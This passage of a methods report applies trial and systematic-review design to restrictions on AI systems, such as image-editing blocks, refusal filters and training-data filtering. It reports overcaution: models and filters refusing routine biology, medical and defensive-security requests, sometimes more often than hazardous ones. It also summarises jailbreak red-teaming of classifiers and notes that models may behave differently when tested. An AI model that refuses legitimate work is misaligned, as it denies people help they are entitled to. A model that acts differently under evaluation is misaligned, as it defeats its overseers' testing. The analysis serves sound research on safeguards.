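Researchers who test a drug report its dose and how long patients took it. For other treatments, McKenzie and colleagues recommend a checklist called TIDieR, which covers what people received, who provided it, how, where, when and how much. An equivalent for AI would record which requests a restriction blocks, which products and users it covers, how long it lasted and how many forbidden requests still succeed. Unless studies all report these details, reviewers cannot tell whether two studies tested the same restriction, and they may be unable to pool the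 results, as happened with bed rest.

It is easy to misjudge what a restriction covers. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and it produced thousands of sexualised images. On 9 January 2026, X limited access to the chatbot to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues recount that journalists found people could still use the same model for free through Grok's own website and mobile app. A study that recorded Grok as "restricted" from that date would have tested a restriction on only one of the ways to reach the model.

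Two restrictions with the same name can also differ greatly in strictness. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. All the developers had some safeguard against biological misuse, but the combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones.

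It also matters whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter run by the provider. Most refusals in this test came from a filter. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%. A reviewer who attributed the whole 44% to the model's training would describe the wrong intervention.

Reviewers also cannot rely on a developer's description of a restriction. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026 and has since replaced, an older model would answer the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) logged 1,945 refusals and found no sign that an older model had answered any of those requests. They used the interface for software developers, so people using Anthropic's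 other products may have had a different experience. If so, a reviewer would have to treat the safeguards in the two settings as different interventions.

### What to compare it with

Suppose that, in one year, 20 in every 10,000 people become the subject of a fake nude if an image service has no restriction. The figure is 15 if users must confirm that the person in the photograph has agreed, 12 if the service blocks the editing of real people, and 10 if no AI system can edit photographs at all. The block then has three different risk ratios:

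| The block compared with | Risk ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12/20 = 0.6 | Is the block better than doing nothing? |
| A confirmation step | 12/15 = 0.8 | Is the block better than a milder measure? |
| No AI editing | 12/10 = 1.2 | How much harm does AI still add? |

All three are correct, but a company could quote the first to show that its restriction works, while a critic could quote the last to show that the service is still dangerous. If a review pooled studies that made different comparisons, the resulting number would not be an answer to any of these questions.

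McKenzie and colleagues advise reviewers to compare a new treatment with the established one, if there is one, instead of with nothing. Many image services already refuse openly sexual requests, so for a company that runs one, the useful comparison is between a block on all editing of real people and its existing refusals.

### Harms that restrictions cause

Cochrane's reviewers choose a few critical outcomes in advance, normally including at least one possible benefit and one possible harm. They summarise no more than seven outcomes, because a long list makes it easier to report only the convenient ones. They shouldn't exclude a study just because it doesn't report an outcome they want, since the researchers may have measured it and left out a disappointing result.

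The most widely studied harm of AI restrictions is over-refusal, or refusing legitimate requests. Okonkwo and colleagues put questions from eight biomedical tests to Claude Fable 5. It refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set modelled on the American medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of 1,122 cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the MedQA questions and none of the rare-disease cases. When the researchers reworded the refused cases more neutrally, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them.

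How much a restriction appears to reduce accuracy depends on whether refusals count as failures. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered, slightly above GPT-5's 96.0%, but on only 79.7% when refusals are counted as failures. The higher figure fairly measures its knowledge only if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. They do not seem to have been especially hard, because the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions it missed. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who needs an answer to every question.

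*HealMed* (2026) reports a very different result. Four models refused between 0% and 0.44% of open-ended medical questions in nine languages, although GPT-4o's rate reached 2% in Zulu. The models and questions were different, and *HealMed* counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no useful information. Reviewers would have to choose a definition of refusal before comparing such figures.

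Real requests provide better evidence than exam questions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised and 11.6% of the others, possibly because attackers often make the same claim. These rates are probably too high, because in a check of 200 responses, the software that detected refusals flagged 50%, while human judges flagged 35%.

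Researchers also have to decide which refusals are wrong. Wintermute and colleagues do not consider their routine tasks perfectly safe, and argue that the right level of strictness depends on who uses a system and what other protections exist. The refusals they recorded are still hard to defend as a deliberate trade-off, because nearly every combination refused routine work more often than concealed hazards. The filters seem to have reacted to words such as "pathogen" and missed dangers hidden in attached data. A review that recorded only refusals of hazardous tasks would have rated the strictest system best.

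A refusal rate is itself a surrogate outcome, because it doesn't show what happened to the person who asked. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have been a real consequence, but they report no result.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to measuring a consequence. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment in two large collections of conversations, to estimate

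τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

T = 1 means that the model refused the user's first request. Y(1) is 1 if the user sends another message after the refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the value if the model had answered instead. E is the average over all refused conversations. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one conversation, so Kireyev estimated Y(0) from similar requests that the model had answered. If 50% of users sent another message after a refusal and 60% would have done so after an answer, τ would be −10 percentage points.

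Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The effect was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six combinations showed no clear effect.

These figures show that refusals can drive people away, but they don't measure whether those people came to harm. The analysis covers requests that moderation software had scored as at least slightly risky, so some of the refusals were presumably correct, and a restriction has worked if it makes a user give up on a dangerous request. Continued use is also hard to interpret. For GPT-3.5, more users seemed to continue after a refusal (although the confidence interval included zero), which Kireyev attributes to persistent users repeating the request.

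None of these studies measured lost work or learning. A researcher could measure them by following people after a refusal and recording how long they took to finish the task, or how they did in a later exam without the chatbot. A refusal could reduce or increase learning, since a student whose chatbot refuses to explain a disease might give up or read a textbook.

Displacement can also cause new harms. A defender who gives up on a cautious chatbot may paste confidential details into a less secure one, and a person who wants fake nudes may find a website that also helps distribute them.

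### Agreeing on what to measure

If researchers count fake nudes in one study, victims in another and blocked requests in a third, reviewers cannot combine the results. Medical researchers address this problem with core outcome sets. The COMET Initiative, which promotes these sets, defines one as an agreed list of outcomes that all trials in an area of health should measure and report as a minimum. Reviewers can then combine trials more easily, and researchers are less able to leave out an inconvenient result.

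*Core Outcome Set-STAndards for Development* (Kirkham, Davis and colleagues, 2017) sets out 11 minimum standards for developing a core outcome set. Developers first specify the setting, condition, population and interventions that the set will cover. They then involve the researchers who will use it, health professionals, and patients or their representatives. They draw on the views of both professionals and patients to write a clearly worded first list of outcomes. Before anyone votes, they fix the rules for scoring, adding and dropping outcomes.

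The voting is often a Delphi survey, in which people score each outcome, see how others scored it, and score it again. For example, *Developing a core outcome set for the treatment of pregnant women*, a plan for research on diabetes in pregnancy, uses a scale from 1 to 9. An outcome enters the set if at least 70% of participants give it 7 or more and fewer than 15% give it 3 or less.

Kirkham and colleagues used a similar survey to choose their own standards, but required 70% support within each group of participants. The second round included 103 developers of core sets and 11 patient representatives, so four patients could stop a proposal from passing automatically even if every developer supported it. The project's managers could still add proposals that fell short, and they added three of the 12 that did.

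Patients should have this power because, as the COMET Initiative notes, they have sometimes named important outcomes that professionals might have missed. Victims of AI harm might also name outcomes that an engineer who counts blocked requests would probably not think to measure. For example, Ding and colleagues describe women who withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment, and schools in Australia and South Korea that let pupils remove their photographs from the yearbook.

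There seems to be no core outcome set for harm from AI systems. COMET's work is limited to health, and AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent. One set for all AI harm would be too broad, because fraud and fake nudes have few outcomes in common. The panel for a set on fake nudes would need to include victims, support organisations, researchers, companies, and people with legitimate reasons to edit photographs, since these people would bear much of the burden of a restriction. The panel would then have to agree on how to measure each outcome, which is a separate task even in medicine.

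### What incident databases can count

Incident databases are a possible source of data on outcomes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that gathers cases from news reports. Such a database can show that a kind of harm has happened, which products were involved and how people misused them. This information may be enough to warn a developer or suggest a restriction worth testing.

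An incident database is much less useful for measuring whether the restriction worked. In July 2025 there were still no precise standards for who must report an AI incident or what counts as one. For example, Ding and colleagues list five news articles about the Grok case from three days in January 2026, which a database could record as one incident or five reports. Neither count would show how many images Grok was producing, which was more than 6,700 an hour, or about 160,000 a day at that rate.

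Changes over time are also unreliable, because the number of reports depends on how much attention the subject gets. Suppose a restriction reduces the number of victims from 1,000 to 700 a year, but publicity about the restriction raises the share of cases that reach the news from 1% to 2%. The database would show a rise from 10 cases to 14, so the restriction would appear to have increased the harm.

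News reports also rarely include the number of people at risk, so reviewers cannot calculate a risk ratio from them. They mostly leave out the harms of restrictions, since few journalists will write about a biologist whose chatbot refused a routine question.

### The protocol question for the image service

The protocol for the running example could state its aim as follows:

> To assess the effects of blocking an AI service from editing photographs of real people, compared with not blocking it, on the number of non-consensual sexual images made with any AI service, among everyone living where the service is available.

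The protocol would then define each part:

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Population | All residents, whether or not they use the service, with separate results for women and girls and for people under 18 |
| Intervention | A block on editing any photograph of a recognisable real person, for all users and on every website, app and developer interface that gives access to the model, for at least six months. Reviewers also record how many test requests still succeed |
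| Main comparison | The same service without the block |
| Second comparison | The same service with a block on sexual edits only |
| Main outcome | New non-consensual sexual images of real people that someone has shared, per 100,000 residents per month, whichever AI service made them |
| Other outcomes on harm prevented | People shown in such images; threats to make or share them; people who leave school, work or online spaces because of them |
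| Outcomes on harm caused | Legitimate edits refused; paid work lost; people who start using unrestricted services to make such images |

The main outcome covers all services because the company's own figures could be badly misleading. Suppose the block cuts the number of these images made with the company's service from 1,000 a month to 100, while the number made with other services rises from 2,000 to 2,700. The company could truthfully report a fall of 90%, but the total would have fallen only from 3,000 to 2,800, or about 7%. Users have plenty of alternatives. A 2026 investigation cited by Ding and colleagues found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women.

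Counting images by the service that made them would also be difficult, because "undressing" apps usually don't disclose which model they use. Counting all the images together avoids this problem. The definition is limited to shared images because the total would miss any that nobody shares. Researchers would probably have to estimate the total from repeated surveys and samples of the websites where people post such images. The number of people who appear in the images should be reported separately, because one user who makes and shares 500 images of a single classmate adds 500 to the count of images and 1 to the count of people.

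There may be no studies that answer a question this specific, which would leave the reviewers with what Thomas and colleagues call an "empty" review. The reviewers could widen the question to any restriction on making sexual images of real people, while keeping full blocks, partial blocks and confirmation steps in separate comparisons. They should put this option in the protocol before they see the studies.

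## Choosing whom to compare and how many are needed

The protocol for the image service compares a block with no block, but it doesn't specify whom researchers should assign to each. They could randomize individual users, school classes, organisations or whole regions. The choice of this unit of randomization depends mainly on how much one person's treatment affects other people.

### Users, classes, organisations and regions

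Randomizing users works well when both the harm and the protection affect only the individual user. For example, a shopping agent that waits for approval before buying protects its user's money and has little effect on other customers.

The image service is harder to test this way. Suppose the company blocks a random half of its users from making fake nudes, and each half would otherwise have made 100. If blocked users persuade unblocked friends to make 60 of these images for them, the total falls by only a fifth, from 200 to 160. But the company will count 0 images in the blocked group and 160 in the other, so the block will look perfect. The people in the photographs also can't be sorted into two groups, because a girl may have both blocked and unblocked classmates.

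Contact between groups can also hide an effect, a problem researchers call contamination. In the earlier example of a fraud warning, 10% of people lost money without the warning and 5% with it. If 40% of the comparison group heard about the warning from friends and benefited just as much, the share of that group losing money would fall to 8%, and the risk ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.625.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how AI affects people's performance. One expected more cheating than in drug trials, because people in the comparison group can easily find a chatbot. The researchers suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or letting them admit violations without penalty after the study.

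A trial of a restriction should not lock participants out of other services. Users will be free to switch once the restriction is in force, so switching is part of its effect. Researchers should record who switches and still count them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why trials of individuals can miss the effect of a general rule. Most social media trials ask one person to quit while that person's friends carry on. In simplified notation, Yᵢ(a, b) is the outcome for person i when that person's treatment is a and everyone else's is b, with 1 for a restriction and 0 for none. The two effects are:

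effect of restricting one person = Yᵢ(1, 0) − Yᵢ(0, 0)

effect of restricting everyone = Yᵢ(1, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0)

Felton compares restricting one person's access to an AI service to giving up smoking alone in a cramped building full of smokers. If a girl never uses an AI image service, restricting her own access has no effect on her, but restricting everyone's access could have a large effect. Only a trial that randomizes whole groups comes close to measuring the effect of restricting everyone.

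A British trial of limits on social media compares whole school year groups. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the researchers plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 30 to 36 year groups. Half the year groups will get an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it at night, and the other half will get the same app without the limits. Pupils in the two halves will still have some contact, through friends and siblings in other years. The limits also exclude messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which families rely on, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

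Smaller units are sometimes enough. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), a trial of AI-written messages about saving resources, assigned friends who had enrolled together to the same group and accepted only one person from each dormitory room.

Organisations are a natural unit of assignment when colleagues share what they learn. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends randomising whole sites if medical staff who use an algorithm influence one another or compete for the same resources. Similarly, security specialists who get early access to a model will tell their colleagues what it finds, so a trial of staged access should assign whole companies.

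Comparing regions works best for the image service, because it lets researchers count victims who never used the service and images that came from other services. They need several regions, because if they compare one country that has the block with one that does not, any other difference between the two could explain the result. *Consort 2010 statement*, the reporting standard for such trials, rules out comparing one group with one other and cites a recommended minimum of four groups on each side.

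### The number of people in a simple trial

The usual formula for comparing two risks is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm (group) of the trial. The risk is p₁ without the restriction and p₂ with it. The value of z₁ is 1.96, as in a 95% confidence interval. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The first bracket squared is then about 7.85.

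If a restriction halves a risk of 10%, the rest of the formula is (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 = 55, so each arm needs about 430 people. The fraud trial had 100 in each arm, so it would have detected a halving about 27% of the time. Many real studies are also small. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants, although most of these studies measured people's performance rather than harm.

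Displacement may also make a halving too much to hope for. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 people in each arm. A stricter standard of proof would add far fewer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tightening the threshold for statistical significance from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200 for new claims about AI. Detecting a halving would then take about 730 people in each arm instead of 430.

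### What it costs to randomize groups

Pupils in the same class have the same teachers and many of the same friends, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and the twentieth pupil adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if classmates are no more alike than pupils from different classes and 1 if they all have the same outcome. The number of people a trial needs grows by the design effect:

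design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group. For classes of 20 with ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 430 people per arm become about 1,250, or 63 classes instead of 22.

A correlation of 0.1 is high. *Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024) describes values below 0.05 as typical. But 0.1 is plausible for fake nudes, since one pupil may make images of several classmates. Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. If ρ were 0.01 in the British trial, its 4,500 pupils would provide about as much information as 1,900 pupils randomized individually.

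Making the groups bigger soon stops helping, because no group can count for more than 1/ρ people. In the earlier example, a restriction halves a risk of 1 in 100 for teenage girls, and a trial that randomized girls individually would need about 4,700 per arm. If the trial instead randomized regions of 10,000 girls, with ρ = 0.001, each region would count as about 900 girls, so the trial would need six regions, or 60,000 girls, per arm.

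Researchers who ignore the grouping get confidence intervals that are too narrow and may report an effect that isn't there. Higgins and colleagues note that many published trials have made this mistake, so reviewers often have to correct the numbers themselves.

Accepting some contamination may require fewer participants than preventing it. If 40% of the comparison group hear about the fraud warning, a trial that randomizes individuals needs about 1,060 people per arm, fewer than the 1,250 needed when randomizing whole classes. *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, the protocol of a Dutch trial on surgical infections, uses a similar argument to reject randomizing hospitals. But contamination would make the fraud-warning trial underestimate the benefit, however many people it included.

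The size of this error is hard to predict. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* cites 14 trials of hip protectors. The ones that randomized groups found large benefits, but the ones that randomized individuals had mixed results. In 34 trials of care for depression, randomizing groups rather than individuals made almost no difference.

### Rare harms

When a harm is rare, the formula simplifies to about 47/p₁ people per arm. A trial designed to detect a halving of the risk therefore needs about 70 cases of harm in total, and it needs more participants to reach that total when the harm is rarer.

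| Risk without the restriction | People per arm to detect a halving | People who must all escape harm to rule out a risk this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 430 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 3 million |

Researchers could recruit enough people to test the first two risks. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would require 940,000 people, which is too many to interview, so researchers would need the records of a service with millions of users. For a risk of 1 in a million, only the largest services have enough users.

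The records must also contain the harm. If only one victim in ten reports it, the trial needs ten times as many people.

The last column of the table comes from the rule of three, which applies when no one in a study is harmed. If the true risk is p, the chance that none of n people is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence limit for the risk is about 3/n.

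*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or 5,700 harmful replies per million similar requests. The limit is higher if many prompts are paraphrases of one another, because the design effect applies to prompts as well as pupils. The limit does not apply to requests unlike those in the test.

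If nobody in either arm of a trial comes to harm, the trial does not show that the restriction works, because the risk ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count. If people have used chatbots for four years without one helping to cause a pandemic, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 53% for the annual risk. That limit is far too high to be reassuring, and it assumes that next year's chatbots will be no more capable than past ones.

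Researchers can instead test single steps towards a catastrophe, for example whether a filter stops a novice from getting usable laboratory instructions. A few good tests can be very informative. Kaur imagines an expert attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. But researchers rarely know these success rates, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it. They also have to assume that the step is necessary for the catastrophe. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no danger on one route does not rule out danger on the others.

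A model of the causal chain multiplies estimates for each step. Suppose 100 people a year want to cause an outbreak with a chatbot's help. Each has a 10% chance of getting usable instructions, anyone who gets them has a 1% chance of making the pathogen, and anyone who makes it has a 10% chance of releasing it successfully. The expected number of outbreaks is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. A filter that halves the chance of getting usable instructions appears to halve the risk, provided that nobody it stops finds them elsewhere. But if all three chances could be ten times higher or lower, the estimate ranges from ten outbreaks a year to one in 100,000 years.

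A safety case combines several kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Engineers developed safety cases for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, whose hazards they could identify in advance and whose design stayed fixed between certifications. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without telling the companies that use it. A safety case can therefore be well argued and still omit an important failure. Reviewers could assess each study in a safety case, but they could not summarise the whole argument as a risk ratio.

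### Leaving people without a safeguard

A trial of a safeguard leaves some people without it, at least for a while. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the safeguard helps and the comparison group keeps its existing protection. For example, if a company adds a confirmation step for half its users, the other half keep their existing protection. But it would be wrong to switch off a working filter against sexual images of children just to create a comparison group.

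Consent is a particular problem for the image service because users can agree to take part, but the people in the photographs they edit cannot, and most would never know about the trial. An ethics committee would have to weigh the risk on their behalf. It should also consider the risks to the people under the restriction. For example, the registration of the British social media trial, which an ethics committee approved in May 2026, lists the bullying of pupils who miss social events as a risk.

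*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* argues that it is unethical to expose people to research risks when fewer participants would have been enough, or when bias makes the results useless. It therefore advises against randomizing groups unless necessary.

Researchers can instead compare two strengths of restriction, so that nobody goes unprotected. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes a pilot, commissioned by the British government, of three kinds of social media restriction, including a limit of 15 minutes a day. The pilot was a qualitative study of teenagers' experiences, so it could not estimate which restriction worked best.

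The drawback is that a trial comparing two restrictions needs more people, because the difference between them is smaller than the difference between either one and no restriction. In the previous section's example, 20 in 10,000 people became the subject of a fake nude with no restriction, 15 with a confirmation step and 12 with a block. A trial would need about 39,000 people per arm to compare the block with no restriction, and about 235,000 per arm to compare the block with the confirmation step.

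Researchers can also randomize when each group gets the safeguard, as in a stepped-wedge trial, where groups get it one after another until all have it. No group goes without it permanently, and a company that cannot introduce it everywhere at once has to make some groups wait anyway. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies could learn a lot at little cost if they planned these staggered releases with academics.

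### Models that change during a trial

AI developers may replace a model before a trial of it ends. Four leading models came out during an eight-week trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. Developers can also update a model without changing its name. While planning its study, one team that Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update.

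If a model update reaches both arms at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the average effect over a period in which the model changed. If the update reaches only one arm, the researchers can no longer separate its effect from the restriction's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the same model version throughout the trial, which usually requires the developer's help.

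Some restrictions, such as an approval step before each payment, can stay the same when a company replaces its AI model, so a trial of one may remain useful for years. A filter's effect depends more on what the model could do without it, so an old result may be of little use for a new model.

Large services can also shorten a trial by including more people. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 people a year, a year-long trial needs about 47,000 people per arm to detect a halving of that rate, and a one-month trial needs about 565,000. But a month may be too short for displacement to appear, which would make a block look better than it is.

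## Laboratory tests of capability restrictions

Most of the evidence on capability restrictions comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers give a model requests or tasks and count how many succeed. These tests avoid many of the difficulties of a trial. They can take days instead of months, they leave nobody unprotected, and researchers can try the same requests on a model with and without the restriction. But they don't measure whether anyone comes to harm.

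A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced in October 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the training data and practice exercises but kept general coding, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company then tested how often the model could exploit real flaws in software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

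The effect of the restriction is the difference between the two versions of the new model, 9.5 percentage points. Without the restriction, the upgrade from K3 would have added about 57 points, so the restriction removed about a sixth of the gain. The restricted model, which was released free to the public, still solved 2.4 times as many hacking tasks as K3.

K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of extra training, according to the announcement on Kimi's website. This may be one reason for the modest effect. If Moonshot made its cuts only in the extra training, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot also deliberately kept general coding skill, which helps with hacking.

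The size of the effect is uncertain too. If the test had 200 tasks, the confidence interval for the drop would run from about 3 to 16 points, and it would apply only to these two versions. Two training runs with identical data can produce somewhat different models, so a reviewer who wanted to know how well the method works in general would need several models trained each way. Trials that randomize whole groups, such as school classes, have the same problem.

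### How developers restrict a capability

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, distinguishes between measures that prevent a model from having a dangerous ability and measures that prevent it from using one. Moonshot's cuts are of the first kind. Developers can use keywords or a separate model to find dangerous documents and remove them before training. They can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but the forum warns that modest further training may restore it.

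To test either method, researchers give exam questions or practical tasks to models with and without the treatment. They should also test abilities the treatment wasn't meant to remove, because the same biology helps people develop vaccines and modify pathogens. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the cuts didn't ruin its coding. To measure how much they reduced its coding ability, if at all, a reviewer would need the uncut version's score on the same test.

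In refusal training, developers show a model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them. The model keeps the ability to fulfill those requests. Researchers test the model with forbidden requests, some worded to get past the training, and with harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was worse at hacking than leading American models, with an overall score of 32.2% compared with their average of 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A reviewer who looked only at the low score might have attributed it to a safeguard rather than to K3's weaker ability.

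Filters are separate programs that check the user's request, the model's answer or both. They are easy to test because the company can switch them off. Anthropic, for example, released the same model as Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Any difference between the two on the same tasks should come from the safeguards. But filters protect only the copies of a model that the provider runs, so they are little use once people have downloaded an open-weight model. This makes removing training material more attractive to a company like Moonshot.

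An image service could use all of these methods by training its model without nude pictures, training it to refuse requests to undress people, and checking every finished image for a naked body with a real person's face. A test of the whole service would not show which method had stopped a request, so researchers would also have to test each method separately.

### A study of filtered training data

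*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied the removal of training material more thoroughly than a single product release allows. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on tests of that subject, and the researchers detected no loss in unrelated abilities.

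They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on dangerous text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models whose developers had added protection after the main training. This is useful evidence for open-weight models because a developer cannot supervise what people do with a copy.

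The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also tiny by current standards, less than a four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may work out dangerous knowledge by combining harmless pieces, and a larger model is presumably better at this. Moonshot's smaller effect doesn't show whether model size matters, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming more than weapons biology overlaps with most other subjects.

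### A developer's test of its filters

Anthropic's researchers reported both kinds of error in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They added two filters to a model, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

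Even such a small share matters if attacks are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are serious attacks. The filters would reduce successful attacks from 86 to about 4. If the 0.38-point difference is real, the filters would also refuse 38,000 harmless conversations, or about 460 for every attack they stop. That may be acceptable when the attacks seek help with biological weapons, but not when they seek mild insults.

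The 4.4% figure is the share of attempts that succeed, and attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who tried 20 times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be lower if people repeat failed ideas or higher if they learn from them.

Tests with human attackers capture some of this persistence. In one, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past an early version of the filters. None found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to use it. The company then opened an improved version to the public for a week, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. A review that included only the first test would have reported that nobody fully defeated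 the filters.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that helped test Kimi K3, measures how long its experts need to find a general way around a model's safeguards. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to bypass might discourage a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate, but it would hardly stop a criminal group.

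### Suppressed heartbeats and higher death rates

All these results are surrogate outcomes. The hacking test counts solved tasks rather than break-ins, and the filter test counts answers rather than people hurt by them. A surrogate is useful if changing it reliably changes the harm. Before the CAST trial, doctors wrongly assumed this was true of irregular heartbeats.

The trial compared drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats with a placebo in heart attack survivors. It enrolled only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the irregular beats, so the treatment had succeeded on the surrogate measure before the comparison began.

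*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The risk ratio is 2.4, with a confidence interval from about 1.5 to 3.7. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but apparently caused other disturbances that were fatal, which nobody could have discovered by counting the irregular beats.

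A capability restriction could fail in the same way. According to ChinaTechNews, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If a restriction made a model less useful to these defenders than to attackers, who may have other tools, break-ins could rise while the score on the hacking test fell. Nothing suggests that this has happened with K3.1 Pro, but the test could not have detected it.

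Medical researchers check a surrogate by collecting trials that measured both the surrogate and the harm, and examining whether treatments that improved the surrogate also reduced the harm. For AI, this would require studies of several restrictions that recorded both test scores and the number of actual victims. No such collection of studies seems to exist.

### When a test result predicts less harm

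Whether a good test result leads to less harm depends on three things. The attackers must behave like the testers, they must have no equally good substitute, and the restricted capability must be the bottleneck, the thing they could not do without. A simple model combines these conditions:

relative fall in harm = s × (1 − d) × (1 − h₀/h)

Here s is the share of attackers the restriction stops, and d is the share of stopped attackers who switch to an equally good substitute. An attacker who gets the AI system's help has a chance h of causing harm, and one who gets no such help has a chance h₀. The stopped attackers are assumed to be as dangerous as the rest.

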